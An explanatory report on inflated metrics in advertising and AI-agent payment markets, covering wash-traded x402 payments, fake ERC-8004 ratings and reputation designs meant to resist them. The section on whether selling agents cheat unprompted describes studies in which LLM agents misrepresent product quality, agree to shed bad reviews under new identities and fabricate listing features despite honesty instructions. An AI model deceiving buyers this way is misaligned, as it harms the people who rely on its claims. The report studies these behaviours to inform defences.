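In early 2017 JPMorgan Chase's ads were running on about 400,000 websites a month. The bank checked 30 days of records and found that only 12,000 of the sites had led to any activity beyond an impression. An employee then opened each one and rejected 7,000 as unsuitable, which left 5,000. Kristin Lemkau, the chief marketing officer, said performance had not deteriorated, but added that it had "only been a few days" (WARC summarises her interview with *The New York Times*).

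This is the weakest of the three cases, though people often cite it as proof that nearly all of the bank's ads were worthless. The bank was reacting to a scandal about ads beside offensive videos and had no control group. Lemkau mentioned only the cost and visibility of impressions, which don't show whether people opened accounts. Removing almost 99% of the sites also removes far less than 99% of the audience. As an executive at the ad-buying company DataXu explained in Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March*, the most popular sites have vastly more readers than the rest, and the bank had probably kept them. Six months after the cut, the bank was using about 10,000 sites.

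The bank could not tell from its records which of the 388,000 sites with no further activity existed only to collect ad money. People click on very few display ads, so a small honest site that showed the bank's ad a hundred times would probably have produced no clicks either.

### Made-for-advertising sites

A made-for-advertising site typically buys visitors cheaply, often through sensational links on other sites, and shows each of them enough ads to earn more than the visit cost. The visitors can all be real. MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting* explains that AI-generated sites also may not trigger the Media Rating Council's criteria for invalid traffic. The council asked measurement firms to report invalid traffic for each site so that buyers could avoid the worst ones, but it took no position on the quality of their content.

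In 2023 the ANA found that about 15% of its members' spending and 21% of their impressions went to made-for-advertising sites, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Many advertisers then began blocking these sites. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) puts their share of spending at 0.4–0.6% during 2025 and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The latest figure comes from 66 advertisers who had joined a programme to measure and reduce waste, so other advertisers probably spend a larger share on them.

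Sites full of machine-written articles are a newer version of the same business. TAG (2026), an advertising industry body that certifies companies against fraud, studied them with the ANA and the data company Fiducia. The study defines "AI slop" as low-value content, mass-produced mainly by AI to make money, with little or no human input. One method classified whole sites across $34 million of spending and found that 2.4% went to slop. The other evaluated individual pages across $15 million of spending, with people checking the pages it flagged, and found 1.3%. The share ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% between advertisers.

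The slop sites scored better than clean sites on the usual metrics. Of their traffic, 0.05% was invalid, against 0.32% for clean sites, and 77.2% of their ads were viewable, against 74.9%. Advertisers also paid more for them, at $7.08 per thousand impressions that passed the quality tests, against $6.15. TAG now advises buyers to treat high viewability and low invalid traffic as a warning sign when a site is also built from a mass-produced template. Thirty per cent of the slop sites used such templates, compared with 1.2% of clean ones.

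TAG compares its 1.3–2.4% for slop with the ANA's 1.1% for made-for-advertising sites, but the two may be percentages of different totals. TAG also says that 88% of slop is on made-for-advertising sites. At the top of TAG's range, that would be 2.1%, almost twice the ANA's figure for all such sites. TAG probably counted only spending on the open web, while almost half of the ANA's total went to internet-connected television.

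TAG did not test whether ads on these sites sell less. Someone reading a machine-written recipe could still buy the saucepan in the ad beside it. An experiment like eBay's, with ads switched off on a random selection of slop sites, could test this.

### Automated bidding on fake conversions

Software now sets many of the bids for search ads. The advertiser names a target, such as $50 per sign-up, and the software estimates how likely each click is to produce one. It bases the estimate on past conversions, meaning the sign-ups or sales that the advertiser's tracking recorded. If some of those conversions are fake, the software bids more for the traffic that produced them.

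For example, two sources each send a furniture shop 1,000 clicks. The honest source produces 20 real sign-ups. The other produces 5 real ones, plus 35 forms that bots filled in with invented names. The bidding software calculates conversion rates of 2% and 4%. At $50 per sign-up, it bids $1.00 for each honest click and $2.00 for each click from the other source. The higher bid wins more of the bad traffic, and the additional fake sign-ups go into the next round of estimates. The shop's report still shows $50 per sign-up from both sources, but a real sign-up costs $50 from the honest source and $400 from the other.

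Fake conversions also defeat smart pricing, which lowered the price of ZeroAccess's clicks because few of them led to sales. A bot that fills in the advertiser's form after clicking raises the price advertisers pay for its clicks.

The argument for this loop is much stronger than the measured evidence. Anura's *Ad fraud detection that eliminates fraudulent traffic*, a sales page for fraud-detection software, says that fake traffic contaminates analytics and attribution data. The most detailed recent figures come from Lunio, which also sells detection. They cover AI Max, a Google setting that gives software more freedom to choose which searches an ad appears on. PPC Land (2026) reports that invalid clicks on retailers' AI Max campaigns rose from 2.46% in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.28% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same accounts, the rate on standard search campaigns fell from 3.72%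 to 3.07%. Lunio has a clear commercial interest, since Search Engine Journal's *AI Max Is Sending Retailers 72% More Invalid Traffic* (2026) is a sponsored page that collects readers' contact details for the company in the weeks before Black Friday.

Lunio found that AI Max campaigns started with a lower rate of invalid clicks than standard campaigns, but the rate rose over nine months. A feedback loop in which fake conversions contaminate the training data would produce that pattern, but so could more varied searches, which could bring in more bots. The advertising firm Smarter Ecommerce found that AI Max was showing ads on a growing range of searches over the same period. By July 2026, about 29% of the impressions credited to "exact match" keywords were for searches that did not match exactly, and most of that change had happened in the previous four months. Lunio also did not measure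 the fake conversions that the feedback loop depends on, only invalid clicks.

DoubleVerify, another seller of verification, reported that fraud and invalid traffic had fallen by 41% in North America among the campaigns it protects. PPC Land points out that the two companies measured different campaigns, so both could be right. In April 2026, Google claimed that AI Max increased conversions by an average of 7%, but fake conversions would inflate that count, so the claim doesn't settle the matter either.

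A direct test would be to remove known fake conversions from the training data of a randomly chosen half of the campaigns and check whether those campaigns then bought less bad traffic. Comparisons with older settings are getting harder because Google scheduled campaigns that use two of these settings to switch to AI Max from 1 September 2026.

### A prediction for buying agents

AI agents are starting to make such purchases. *AI buying agents gain Samsung, iHeartMedia and DIRECTV ad space via Magnite* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agents can now buy ad space from those three companies through Magnite, an ad-selling platform. Magnite did not disclose fees or volumes. An agent that moves its budget towards whichever seller reports the best results does what the furniture shop's bidding software did, and so does an agent that buys research or legal analysis based on reported success rates.

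The history of ad metrics suggests that if agents choose sellers by self-reported success rates, and nobody checks a random sample of the results, reported success will increasingly exceed real success. The gap should be widest for the sellers that gain the most business.

A company with many buying agents could test this prediction in six months by randomly assigning half of them to choose sellers by reported success and half by results the company had checked itself. Someone with no stake in the answer would then grade a random sample of purchases from both groups. For ads, the grader would compare sales with those in a control group that saw no ads. The prediction is false if the agents relying on reports get at least 95% as many confirmed successes per dollar as the others, or if the gap between reported and confirmed success does not grow. The gap should stay small for services that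 an agent can easily check before paying, such as computer code that comes with tests. If it grows just as fast for those services, buyers' inability to observe value is not the cause.

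## Inflated payment counts in AI-agent markets

An x402 payment moves real money, so the number of payments looks like better evidence of demand than the number of ad clicks. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cited more than 138 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base as a sign that agent commerce was "rapidly maturing". The count came from the analytics company Chainalysis. *Agentic payments*, the data company Dune's guide to its own records, classifies such payments as business-to-business commerce with "high" confidence.

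But an operator can also move real money between its own wallets. Ling and colleagues checked for this in July 2026, using 136.7 million payments made on Base over 280 days. In 85% of them, the buyer and seller were the same wallet or wallets in the same linked group.

### Working out who paid whom

The blockchain doesn't label x402 payments, so researchers have to infer which transfers belong to the protocol. When someone signs an authorised USDC transfer, the USDC software on Base records the authorisation. Every x402 payment on Base leaves this record, but so do unrelated transfers. Counting every transfer with such a record gives 140.3 million transfers worth $772 million. Another method counts every USDC transfer sent by any address that has ever submitted an authorised one. This gives a total of $42.3 billion because those addresses also handle large trading and treasury transfers.

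Ling and colleagues counted a payment only if it had the authorisation record and came through a known facilitator, the service that submits the payment. They identified facilitators using two independently maintained lists, which agreed on 29 of 30. This left 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. The largest of the three dollar totals is almost a thousand times the smallest, so a claim about the size of this market is hard to interpret without knowing how payments were counted.

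When a company's agent buys freight prices, the payer is the agent's wallet, which signs the payment. The facilitator appears on the blockchain as the sender of the transaction, although the money isn't its own. An operator, a person or firm that controls many wallets, may control the payer, the seller or both. Readers of the blockchain can identify the payer from the signature and the facilitator from the lists, but nothing on the blockchain identifies the operator.

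Ling and colleagues traced the wallets' funding to identify their operators. They linked wallets that shared a funder if that funder supplied almost nobody outside the group. This rule excluded exchanges and other shared services, which fund many unrelated people. The researchers also linked batches of wallets whose addresses had the same improbable ending. The 112 busiest paying wallets made half of all payments, but once they grouped the wallets, three operators accounted for half.

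### Why most signs of faked trading fail

In wash trading, someone trades with themselves to fake demand. Investigators usually look for trades in identical amounts, activity at regular intervals, and many accounts funded from one source. These signs work in markets where the honest customers are people.

Honest agents also pay identical amounts at regular intervals, and a company that manages wallets for its clients' agents may fund all the wallets from one account. Investigators use bids and changing market prices to find wash trading on exchanges, but x402 payments have neither.

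Researchers can still test whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control, because this test doesn't depend on how the customer behaves. They can trace the money back from the buyer and forward from the seller, and check whether both trails lead to the same party. An honest seller of freight prices keeps the payment or spends it elsewhere, and the facilitator only passes it on. No ordinary purchase requires the seller to send its revenue back to whoever funded the buyers. This test could not have detected click fraud, because that money came from an outside advertiser.

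The timing of payments gives some extra evidence of which ones are fictitious. Wallets that paid advertised services had a strong daily rhythm, probably because people still start much of the genuine work, while wallets that made fictitious payments were almost equally active at every hour. However, this test would wrongly flag an honest agent that runs day and night.

### Fictitious, internal and unattributed payments

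Ling and colleagues call a payment fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if both wallets belong to a linked group that no money ever leaves. They call a payment internal if both wallets belong to a linked group but some of the group's money does leave. They call all other payments unattributed.

| Category | Payments | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 29.0 million | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
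| Internal | 87.2 million | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 20.5 million | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. In about two weeks of November 2025 they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and then all three stopped within the same two seconds.

The largest internal group belongs to the operator lnpay. One funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving wallet and none to an outside seller. The receiving wallet took in $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder. The payments count as internal instead of fictitious only because the other 1.66% was not returned.

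The growth figures also suggest that a few operators accounted for much of the payment count. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 a month to 920. If the market had been attracting new customers, the number of paying wallets would normally have risen.

Genuine trade could be worth at most $20.3 million, the amount the researchers could not prove fictitious. Excluding the internal payments lowers that limit to $12.8 million. At the low end, sellers in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue, received $187,861 from payers with no detected link to them. They received $13.3 million in total, so almost 99% came from their own wallets or wallets linked to them.

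Genuine trade could be below the lower figure, because a seller could fund a wallet through an exchange, buy from itself, and escape the linking rules. It could also be far larger than $187,861, because many honest sellers may not be in the Bazaar.

### Listings with no customers

The number of listed services is just as misleading. In June 2026 the Bazaar had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they shared only 811 receiving wallets. Of those wallets, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. Median lifetime earnings among the 624 were $3.96. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, only 474 returned a working payment request.

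Two wallets accounted for 77% of the listings and together earned about $2,234. Each of the six wallets that earned more than $100,000 had 58 listings or fewer. Some operators were inflating listing counts and others were inflating earnings, so a buyer can't use one number to check the other.

### The cost of a fake payment

Ling and colleagues estimate that repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost facilitators $355,583 in network fees, or 0.26 cents per payment. This estimate used 39 fee records, which mostly reflect prices on one day in June. A second estimate used 612 records spread across facilitators and months, and came to $142,996, or 0.10 cents per payment. The second is probably more accurate, because network fees were lower in the months with the most payments.

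The operator itself pays much less. lnpay's group lost only $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, and a wallet that pays itself loses nothing. The production cost c in the profit formula for fake clicks is therefore almost zero here, so even a tiny reward makes faking payments worthwhile.

Facilitators cover network fees to attract users. By the larger estimate, about $241,000 of the $355,583 they spent covered fees on payments by the operators that Ling and colleagues could name.

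Coinbase runs the largest facilitator, which handled 64% of the payments. According to Coinbase's product updates, it began charging 0.1 cents for each transaction beyond the first 1,000 a month on 1 January 2026. Daily payments dropped by about 684,000 at that date, the start of the largest sustained fall in the period. They had averaged more than two million a day in November, and averaged about 145,500 from January to June.

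We would expect this if the absence of fees had encouraged fake payments. But some operators were shutting down their wallets in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes. The charge is also small. lnpay's 31.6 million payments would have cost it about $31,600, and an operator can look for a facilitator that still charges nothing.

### Rewards for a high count

Ling and colleagues identify two rewards for inflating payment counts. The public index x402scan ranks services by number of completed payments, and several crypto projects promote their tokens by citing payment volume.

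A token called PING rewarded payments more directly, by giving newly created tokens to anyone who made a small x402 payment. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* attributes much of the initial surge in payments to speculative projects such as PING. Many of the buyers may have been real people who wanted the token, so their payments were not necessarily fake, but they still inflated a payment count that others read as demand for services.

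The evidence on motive is circumstantial. Ling and colleagues show that rewards existed and that payments cost almost nothing. They do not show that lnpay or any other operator collected a reward, and they make no claim about anyone's intent.

### Internal payments that may reflect real customers

A company might let customers pay by card for services their agents use, then record each use as a payment between two of its own wallets. The customers are real, but on the blockchain the company looks the same as a wash trader. This could be true of lnpay, which Ling and colleagues, citing its product page, give as an example of a company that manages agents' wallets this way.

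They reply that such payments are still internal bookkeeping and, like entries in the payment company Stripe's own ledger, are not sales. That is a good reason not to count 31.6 million payments as 31.6 million independent purchases, but it doesn't show whether lnpay has customers. An auditor could check by comparing lnpay's invoices with its payments.

The main result does not depend on lnpay. If the researchers count all of lnpay's payments as genuine, 61.90% of the total is still fictitious or internal. The share is 72.38% if they instead count as genuine the payments of every group linked only by shared funding.

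Unattributed payers may also be fake. Seven people classified a sample of wallets by their behaviour, and Ling and colleagues trained statistical models on the 438 clear cases. By majority vote, the models classified 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like fakes. This evidence is weak because both the people and the models may have misclassified legitimate automation as fake, so Ling and colleagues leave it out of their main results.

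### The Anduin dataset

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) uses another large set of x402 payments to test a method of rating sellers. Its researchers, at Circle, which issues USDC, assembled data on 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, made from 23 March to 26 August 2026.

The totals differ from Ling's partly because the Anduin data start after November and December 2025, when 107.3 million of the 136.7 million payments in Ling's count took place. But Anduin covers 16 blockchains, while Ling's main count covers only Base. Ling and colleagues also made a rougher count for the Solana blockchain and found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million.

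The Anduin rules also include more kinds of payment. They cover a second stablecoin, USDT, and accept an authorised transfer if either the facilitator or the seller is known, whereas Ling and colleagues always required a known facilitator.

Finally, Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, which made up 20% of Ling's count. They kept payments within linked groups, so a group like lnpay's would stay in the data, and the 66.1 million is not an estimate of genuine purchases. Neither paper gives a total for Base alone over the three months both cover, so the size of each effect is unknown.

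The Anduin data also show that payments per day rose from 271,000 to 622,000 while their daily value fell by about a fifth, from $42,600 to $34,000. The earlier averages cover the 90 days to 21 June, which had 24.4 million payments worth $3.83 million. That leaves about 41.6 million payments worth $2.3 million for the remaining 67 days, which the later averages cover. A move to cheaper services could explain the change, but so could an increase in fake payments.

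Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 made another payment in the next 30 days. Grigera Naón reports a Chainalysis figure that around 90% of "qualifying active wallets" received another deposit within 30 days, but that figure excludes wallets that were not active enough to qualify. Repeat deposits are also poor evidence of real customers, because operators keep refilling their own wallets. Ling and colleagues found that only about 2% of the wallets in the fictitious and internal groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all wallets.

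### Other counts and Coinbase's changes

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. The protocol's website reported $24 million, the data company Allium found about $3 million, and the analytics company Artemis got $1.6 million after removing suspected wash trades. Levine prefers the smallest figure. His preference is more credible because he works for a crypto investment firm, which would benefit from a larger number.

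Estimates for longer periods also disagree. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses Artemis data that excludes identified wash trades and tests. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a much higher total from the trading firm Keyrock. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the analytics company TRM Labs, gives a later count.

| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
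|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| OpenZeppelin, citing Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
| Hodge, before filtering | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

Hodge's total covers a longer period than Keyrock's but is $20 million lower, so the filters cannot be the only reason the totals differ. Outsiders also can't check Artemis's filter. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, explains that Artemis keeps the details secret so that projects cannot evade it.

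Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half of the value, $25.6 million, remained. These filters are probably too lenient, since a group like lnpay's, with 337 paying wallets, would pass all three.

Hodge then estimated that AI agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining purchases by value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The rest may have come from ordinary scripts. Both ends of the range include only wallets whose payments vary in size. This excludes an agent that pays the same amount each time it looks up freight prices, for example, and Hodge acknowledges that the estimate may therefore be too low.

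Coinbase does not appear to have replied publicly to Ling's study, but it has changed some of the conditions that made payments easy to fake. It now charges for its facilitator and has set a minimum payment of 0.1 cents. The minimum does little to deter an operator that pays itself, because the operator gets the money back.

Coinbase has also introduced codes that record which app offered a service, which facilitator handled the payment and which client started it. The codes should make x402 payments easier to identify, though one operator can still run two programs with different codes. Coinbase says the codes enable "rewards tracking". If developers start paying rewards for each recorded payment, operators will have another reason to inflate the count.

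## Ratings and rankings that buying agents rely on

A buying agent that distrusts payment counts can look at ratings instead. Unlike a payment count, a rating is supposed to describe how good the service was. But software can post ratings as easily as it can make payments.

### A public registry of agents' ratings

The ERC-8004 reputation standard went live on Ethereum in late January 2026, and on Base and BNB Smart Chain a few days later. The owner of an agent registers it and receives a token, which can point to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. Customers then post ratings, each with a number and up to two labels such as "uptime" or "trust". The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but nobody had launched one on these blockchains by 13 May 2026.

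*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counts 173,473 registered agents up to that date. Only roughly 12,000 of them had a valid file that listed at least one service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base). The researchers didn't check whether the services worked, so the number of working agents is probably lower.

The ratings are concentrated among very few reviewers:

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | Median cost of posting a rating |
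|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BSC | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

These add up to 155,300 ratings. Ramji and colleagues, who cite the same study, put the total at fewer than 4,000. They don't explain the figure, but they probably counted reviewers instead of ratings, since the three blockchains had 3,767 reviewers in total. Or they may have used the total for Ethereum alone. The error matters because they dismiss ratings as too scarce to be useful. Ratings are plentiful, but few come from reviewers who look independent.

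To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged wallets that led back to the same funder. A shared funder is weak evidence by itself because an exchange or wallet company can fund many unrelated people. The behaviour of some groups is more convincing. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. On BSC, 20 wallets with one funder posted 21,863 ratings, almost three quarters of that blockchain's total.

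Payment records provide evidence that doesn't depend on funding. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made an authorised USDC transfer, the kind that x402 uses, so they can't have used one to pay the agents they rated. Some may have paid by other means or from a different wallet. A reviewer can attach proof of payment to a rating, but nobody checks it. Of the few ratings on Base with such proof, 92.6% were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

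The motive is clearer on Ethereum than on Base. On Ethereum, 81% of the rated agents that listed a service had ratings from flagged reviewers, compared with 26% of all rated agents. When these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones had raised their scores by a median of 15.9 points. We would expect this if sellers were trying to attract customers.

On Base, however, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no description file, and almost all of those had flagged ratings. A buyer couldn't have learned from the registry what such an agent sold, so a wish to win customers doesn't explain the ratings well. Whoever posted them may have been testing software or hoping for a reward for activity. On BSC, flagged ratings usually lowered scores. The study did not measure whether any buying agent relied on these scores or lost money as a result.

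### How many fake ratings it takes

The registry has no official score. A buyer chooses which reviewers and labels to include, and the registry returns the average. The standard warns that including every reviewer exposes the average to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many reviewers. It leaves identifying trustworthy reviewers to other services, which had not yet appeared when the study ended.

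The registry's software accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single new rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even honest reviewers use incompatible scales. Some post 1 for "yes", some give marks out of five, and hundreds of entries on Base record revenue in dollars.

A buyer can ignore anything outside the range from 0 to 100, but this only means that the faker needs more ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of fake 100s needed to raise the average to a target t is:

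k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

An agent with ten ratings that average 85 needs five fake ones to reach 90. Those five would cost about 1.4 cents on Base. The median agent in the study needed one, because most agents have few ratings. A seller that charges a tenth of a cent per call would recover the cost of one fake rating on Base after three extra calls, assuming the calls cost nothing to serve.

Using the median instead of the average would prevent one extreme rating from dominating, since a faker would have to control about half of the ratings to move the median much. But flagged reviewers had already written 96% of the ratings on BSC and 93% on Base, so the buyer would still have to decide whose ratings to count.

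### Whether selling agents cheat unprompted

The people suspected so far run the wallets, but a selling agent might also decide to mislead buyers by itself. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), with ten selling agents and ten buying agents trading over ten rounds. All the agents ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality item cost $2 and sold for $3. Only the seller knew the true quality before the sale, so a seller could make $6 by passing off a low-quality item as a high-quality one, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. After the sale, buyers could leave a good or bad rating.

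The researchers report high rates of "manipulation intent". To measure it, they interrupted the sellers each round and asked them to choose between two options, one of which the researchers had classified as exploitative.

| What the seller agreed to do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sell low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
| Take a new identity to erase many bad reviews | 63.4% |
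| Sell low quality while buyers have no information about sellers | 43.4% |
| Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Act dishonestly while ratings are delayed | 16.2% |

These answers measure what a model picks in an interview, which may differ from what it does in the market. Some of the options also aren't clearly dishonest. Ordinary shops, for example, cut prices to attract their first customers, and sellers in this simulation couldn't change their prices anyway. In the question about a new identity, sellers read that they had committed fraud, whether or not they had.

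In the market itself, sellers misrepresented about 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13%. This was partly prompted by their instructions, which gave profit as their sole objective, allowed them to advertise any quality, and included a worked example of the profit from lying.

The simulation is also a poor test of whether ratings keep sellers honest, because the buyers bought every item on sale, so a bad rating never lost a seller any sales. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller who cared only about profit would have lied every time, so the simulated sellers were much more honest than purely profit-seeking sellers would have been.

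Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A seller that advertised high quality could put up $8, and a buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 per run, and the buyers' total benefit almost doubled. The deposit works here because the simulation can check an item's true quality with certainty, a check that a buyer of legal analysis would not have.

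Yang, Fan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that agents mislead buyers in the preprint *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), because they examined what sellers wrote in their listings. They gave selling agents some of a product's true features, showed them rivals' listings and asked them to write their own. They counted a claim as fabricated if the product did not have the feature. With competitive pressure added to the prompt, the agents fabricated at rates of 63–80%, even though they were also told to be honest.

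### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace usually can't check whether a coat is waterproof, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues propose a rule for lowering a seller's rating based on them:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

The penalty is zero if the complaint rate is below τ. The seller's current rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, is r, while c sets the overall severity and λ determines how much more a highly rated seller loses. In the simulation, τ is about 7.5% and λ is about 3.6.

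An honest seller loses none of its rating if 6% of its buyers complain by mistake. If 12% complain, a seller with five stars loses about 1.6 times as much of its rating as a seller with two and a half. The reasoning is that buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller, so the same number of complaints against one is a sign of more lies.

In the simulations, this rule did better than the other penalties tested, counting both misled buyers and sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. But the marketplace has to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from its best-behaved sellers, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. It also has to assume how much less buyers question a trusted seller, because complaint records don't show this. All the complaints in the model come from buyers, but in a registry like ERC-8004, a rival could post false complaints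 for less than a cent each.

The rule protects buyers mainly by reducing the sales of low-rated agents that lie. To make the selling agents more honest, the researchers added a short note to an agent's prompt whenever its rating fell, suggesting that it reconsider its behavior. Agents then fabricated much less, while agents whose lies carried no penalty continued as before. Stating the rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. A company that profits from false claims has little reason to give its agent such a note.

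### Starting again under a new name

A lower rating also does little to deter a seller that can abandon its identity. Ad networks had the same problem with click fraud, because obscure publishers they expelled could rejoin through another middleman.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses when a reputation is valuable enough to keep an agent honest. In the paper's model, a good and well-established reputation brings in more business. This gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal, because clients entrust it with larger sums.

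Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of its clients' money each month and earns a 5% fee. It could steal $800, then spend $50 on setting up a new identity. That leaves $750, compared with $50 for an honest month. The $700 difference equals 14 months of fees, so stealing is more profitable if the agent can rebuild its business in less than 14 months, even if it earns nothing in the meantime.

The marketplace can change this by requiring a deposit, which the agent loses if it cheats. If tying up the money costs the agent 2% a month, the deposit has to be about $714 for an honest month to earn as much as a theft. A smaller deposit may be enough for an agent that cares about its future income. This calculation also leaves out the cost of doing good work, which makes honesty less attractive. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits make honest business more expensive too.

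The danger is greatest with agents that hold other people's money. A seller that charges a tenth of a cent per call for freight prices can take very little from each customer before the customer notices. But its reputation could still be worth something to somebody else. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token with its ratings attached, so an honest owner could sell it to a buyer who plans to cheat.

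### Anduin's rating based on shared customers

If anyone can write a rating, a buyer might do better to look at where other buyers spend their money. Anduin, the rating method that Ramji and colleagues developed at Circle, uses this spending instead of reviews.

Suppose a buying agent has spent $4 with a weather service and now needs freight prices. Two other buyers use both that weather service and the same freight seller. The first has spent $8 with each, and the second has spent $1 with each.

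A simple method is to count the freight seller's customers. A rival could create 1,000 wallets, have each buy from the rival's own shop, and get back all the money except the network fees. A slightly better method counts only customers who also use the weather service. The rival's wallets would then have to buy something there too, but a tiny purchase is enough, so the attack still costs little more than the fees.

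Anduin instead measures how much trust can flow from the buying agent to the freight seller. Trust passes from the agent to the weather service, then to another buyer, then to the freight seller, and no step can carry more than the amount paid. The first buyer could carry $4, because that is all the agent has spent with the weather service. The second could carry $1. Ramji and colleagues tested three ways of combining such paths:

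- In the strictest version, both buyers share the agent's $4, so the freight seller scores 4.
- In the second version, each buyer can use the full $4 separately, so the score is 4 + 1 = 5.
- In the third version, the agent's $4 is multiplied by the number of buyers who connect the two services. That makes $8, which the buyers share. Together they could carry $9, so the score is 8.

The rival's 1,000 wallets are no longer much use. To get a score of 8 under any of these versions, the rival has to spend at least $8 with the weather service and doesn't get that money back. Dividing the spending among more wallets doesn't reduce the total. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's score cannot exceed what its operator has paid to services the buyer already uses.

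They tested the methods on 813 buyers who went on to pay a new seller within 30 days. For each method, they checked how often it ranked that seller first, then calculated what it would cost to put a fake seller first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
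| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, third version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The 813 buyers had spent a total of $41,331. Manipulating Anduin would cost 20% of that, compared with 0.9% for the count of shared customers, and Anduin is almost as accurate as the count. An attacker who wants only the biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612, could take first place in its ranking under Anduin for $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

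Ramji and colleagues overstate the cost of reaching first place in the usage ranking. They define usage as the number of different customers, but their figure assumes 12.8 million fees and the data contain only 136,646 buyers, so they must have counted payments instead. At their assumed fee of 1.7 cents, a fake seller could have more customers than any real one for about $2,300. The cost could be lower still, because Coinbase charges 0.1 cents per payment and some facilitators charge nothing. At Coinbase's fee, even 12.8 million payments would cost only $12,800.

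Anduin's security depends on the attacker not owning any service that the buyer already uses. If the rival also owned the weather service, it could spend any amount there from its own wallets and get the money back. An operator could set up this attack by running one cheap, honest service and waiting for customers. The risk is realistic because two wallets accounted for most of the listings in Coinbase's catalogue.

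The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the fake seller. Anduin can't rank anything for a buyer that has made no purchases yet, and it can't rank a new seller until that seller shares a customer with a service the buyer uses.

Anduin succeeded in the test when it predicted whom a buyer would pay next, so the test measured a service's popularity rather than its quality. Some of the payments it predicted may have been one operator moving its own money, since the data still include payments within linked groups. Circle issues USDC, so it has a reason to favour a rating system based on payments.

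### Limiting what a buyer can lose

A buyer could also accept that some ratings will be wrong and limit how much it pays unfamiliar sellers. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that does this. Each agent trusts other agents up to a set dollar amount. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment.

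Suppose honest agents have extended $10 of trust to each of two wallets that belong to a fraudster. The fraudster can create thousands of other wallets and declare unlimited trust between them, but every payment from an honest agent must still pass through one of the first two. Honest agents therefore never have more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at once. The system reserves the trust that each payment uses, then releases it after a good review or permanently removes it after a bad one.

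This lets a dishonest buyer sabotage the network by leaving bad reviews that use up the trust between honest agents. To make that expensive, AgentValve gives a buyer a route into the honest part of the network only after the buyer has paid honest sellers and reviewed them favourably. It also limits the length of each chain. With chains of at most four steps, for example, a buyer could destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar it paid to honest sellers.

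Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake identities, and losses stayed within the limit. But approving a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment in the Anduin data was 1 cent. The system is therefore better suited to larger purchases. It also needs someone to choose a set of honest agents to extend the first trust.

### What sways a buying agent

Ratings and rankings matter only if buying agents respond to them. Lei's simulation provides little evidence on this because its agents bought everything. Two experiments from 2025 tested agents' choices directly.

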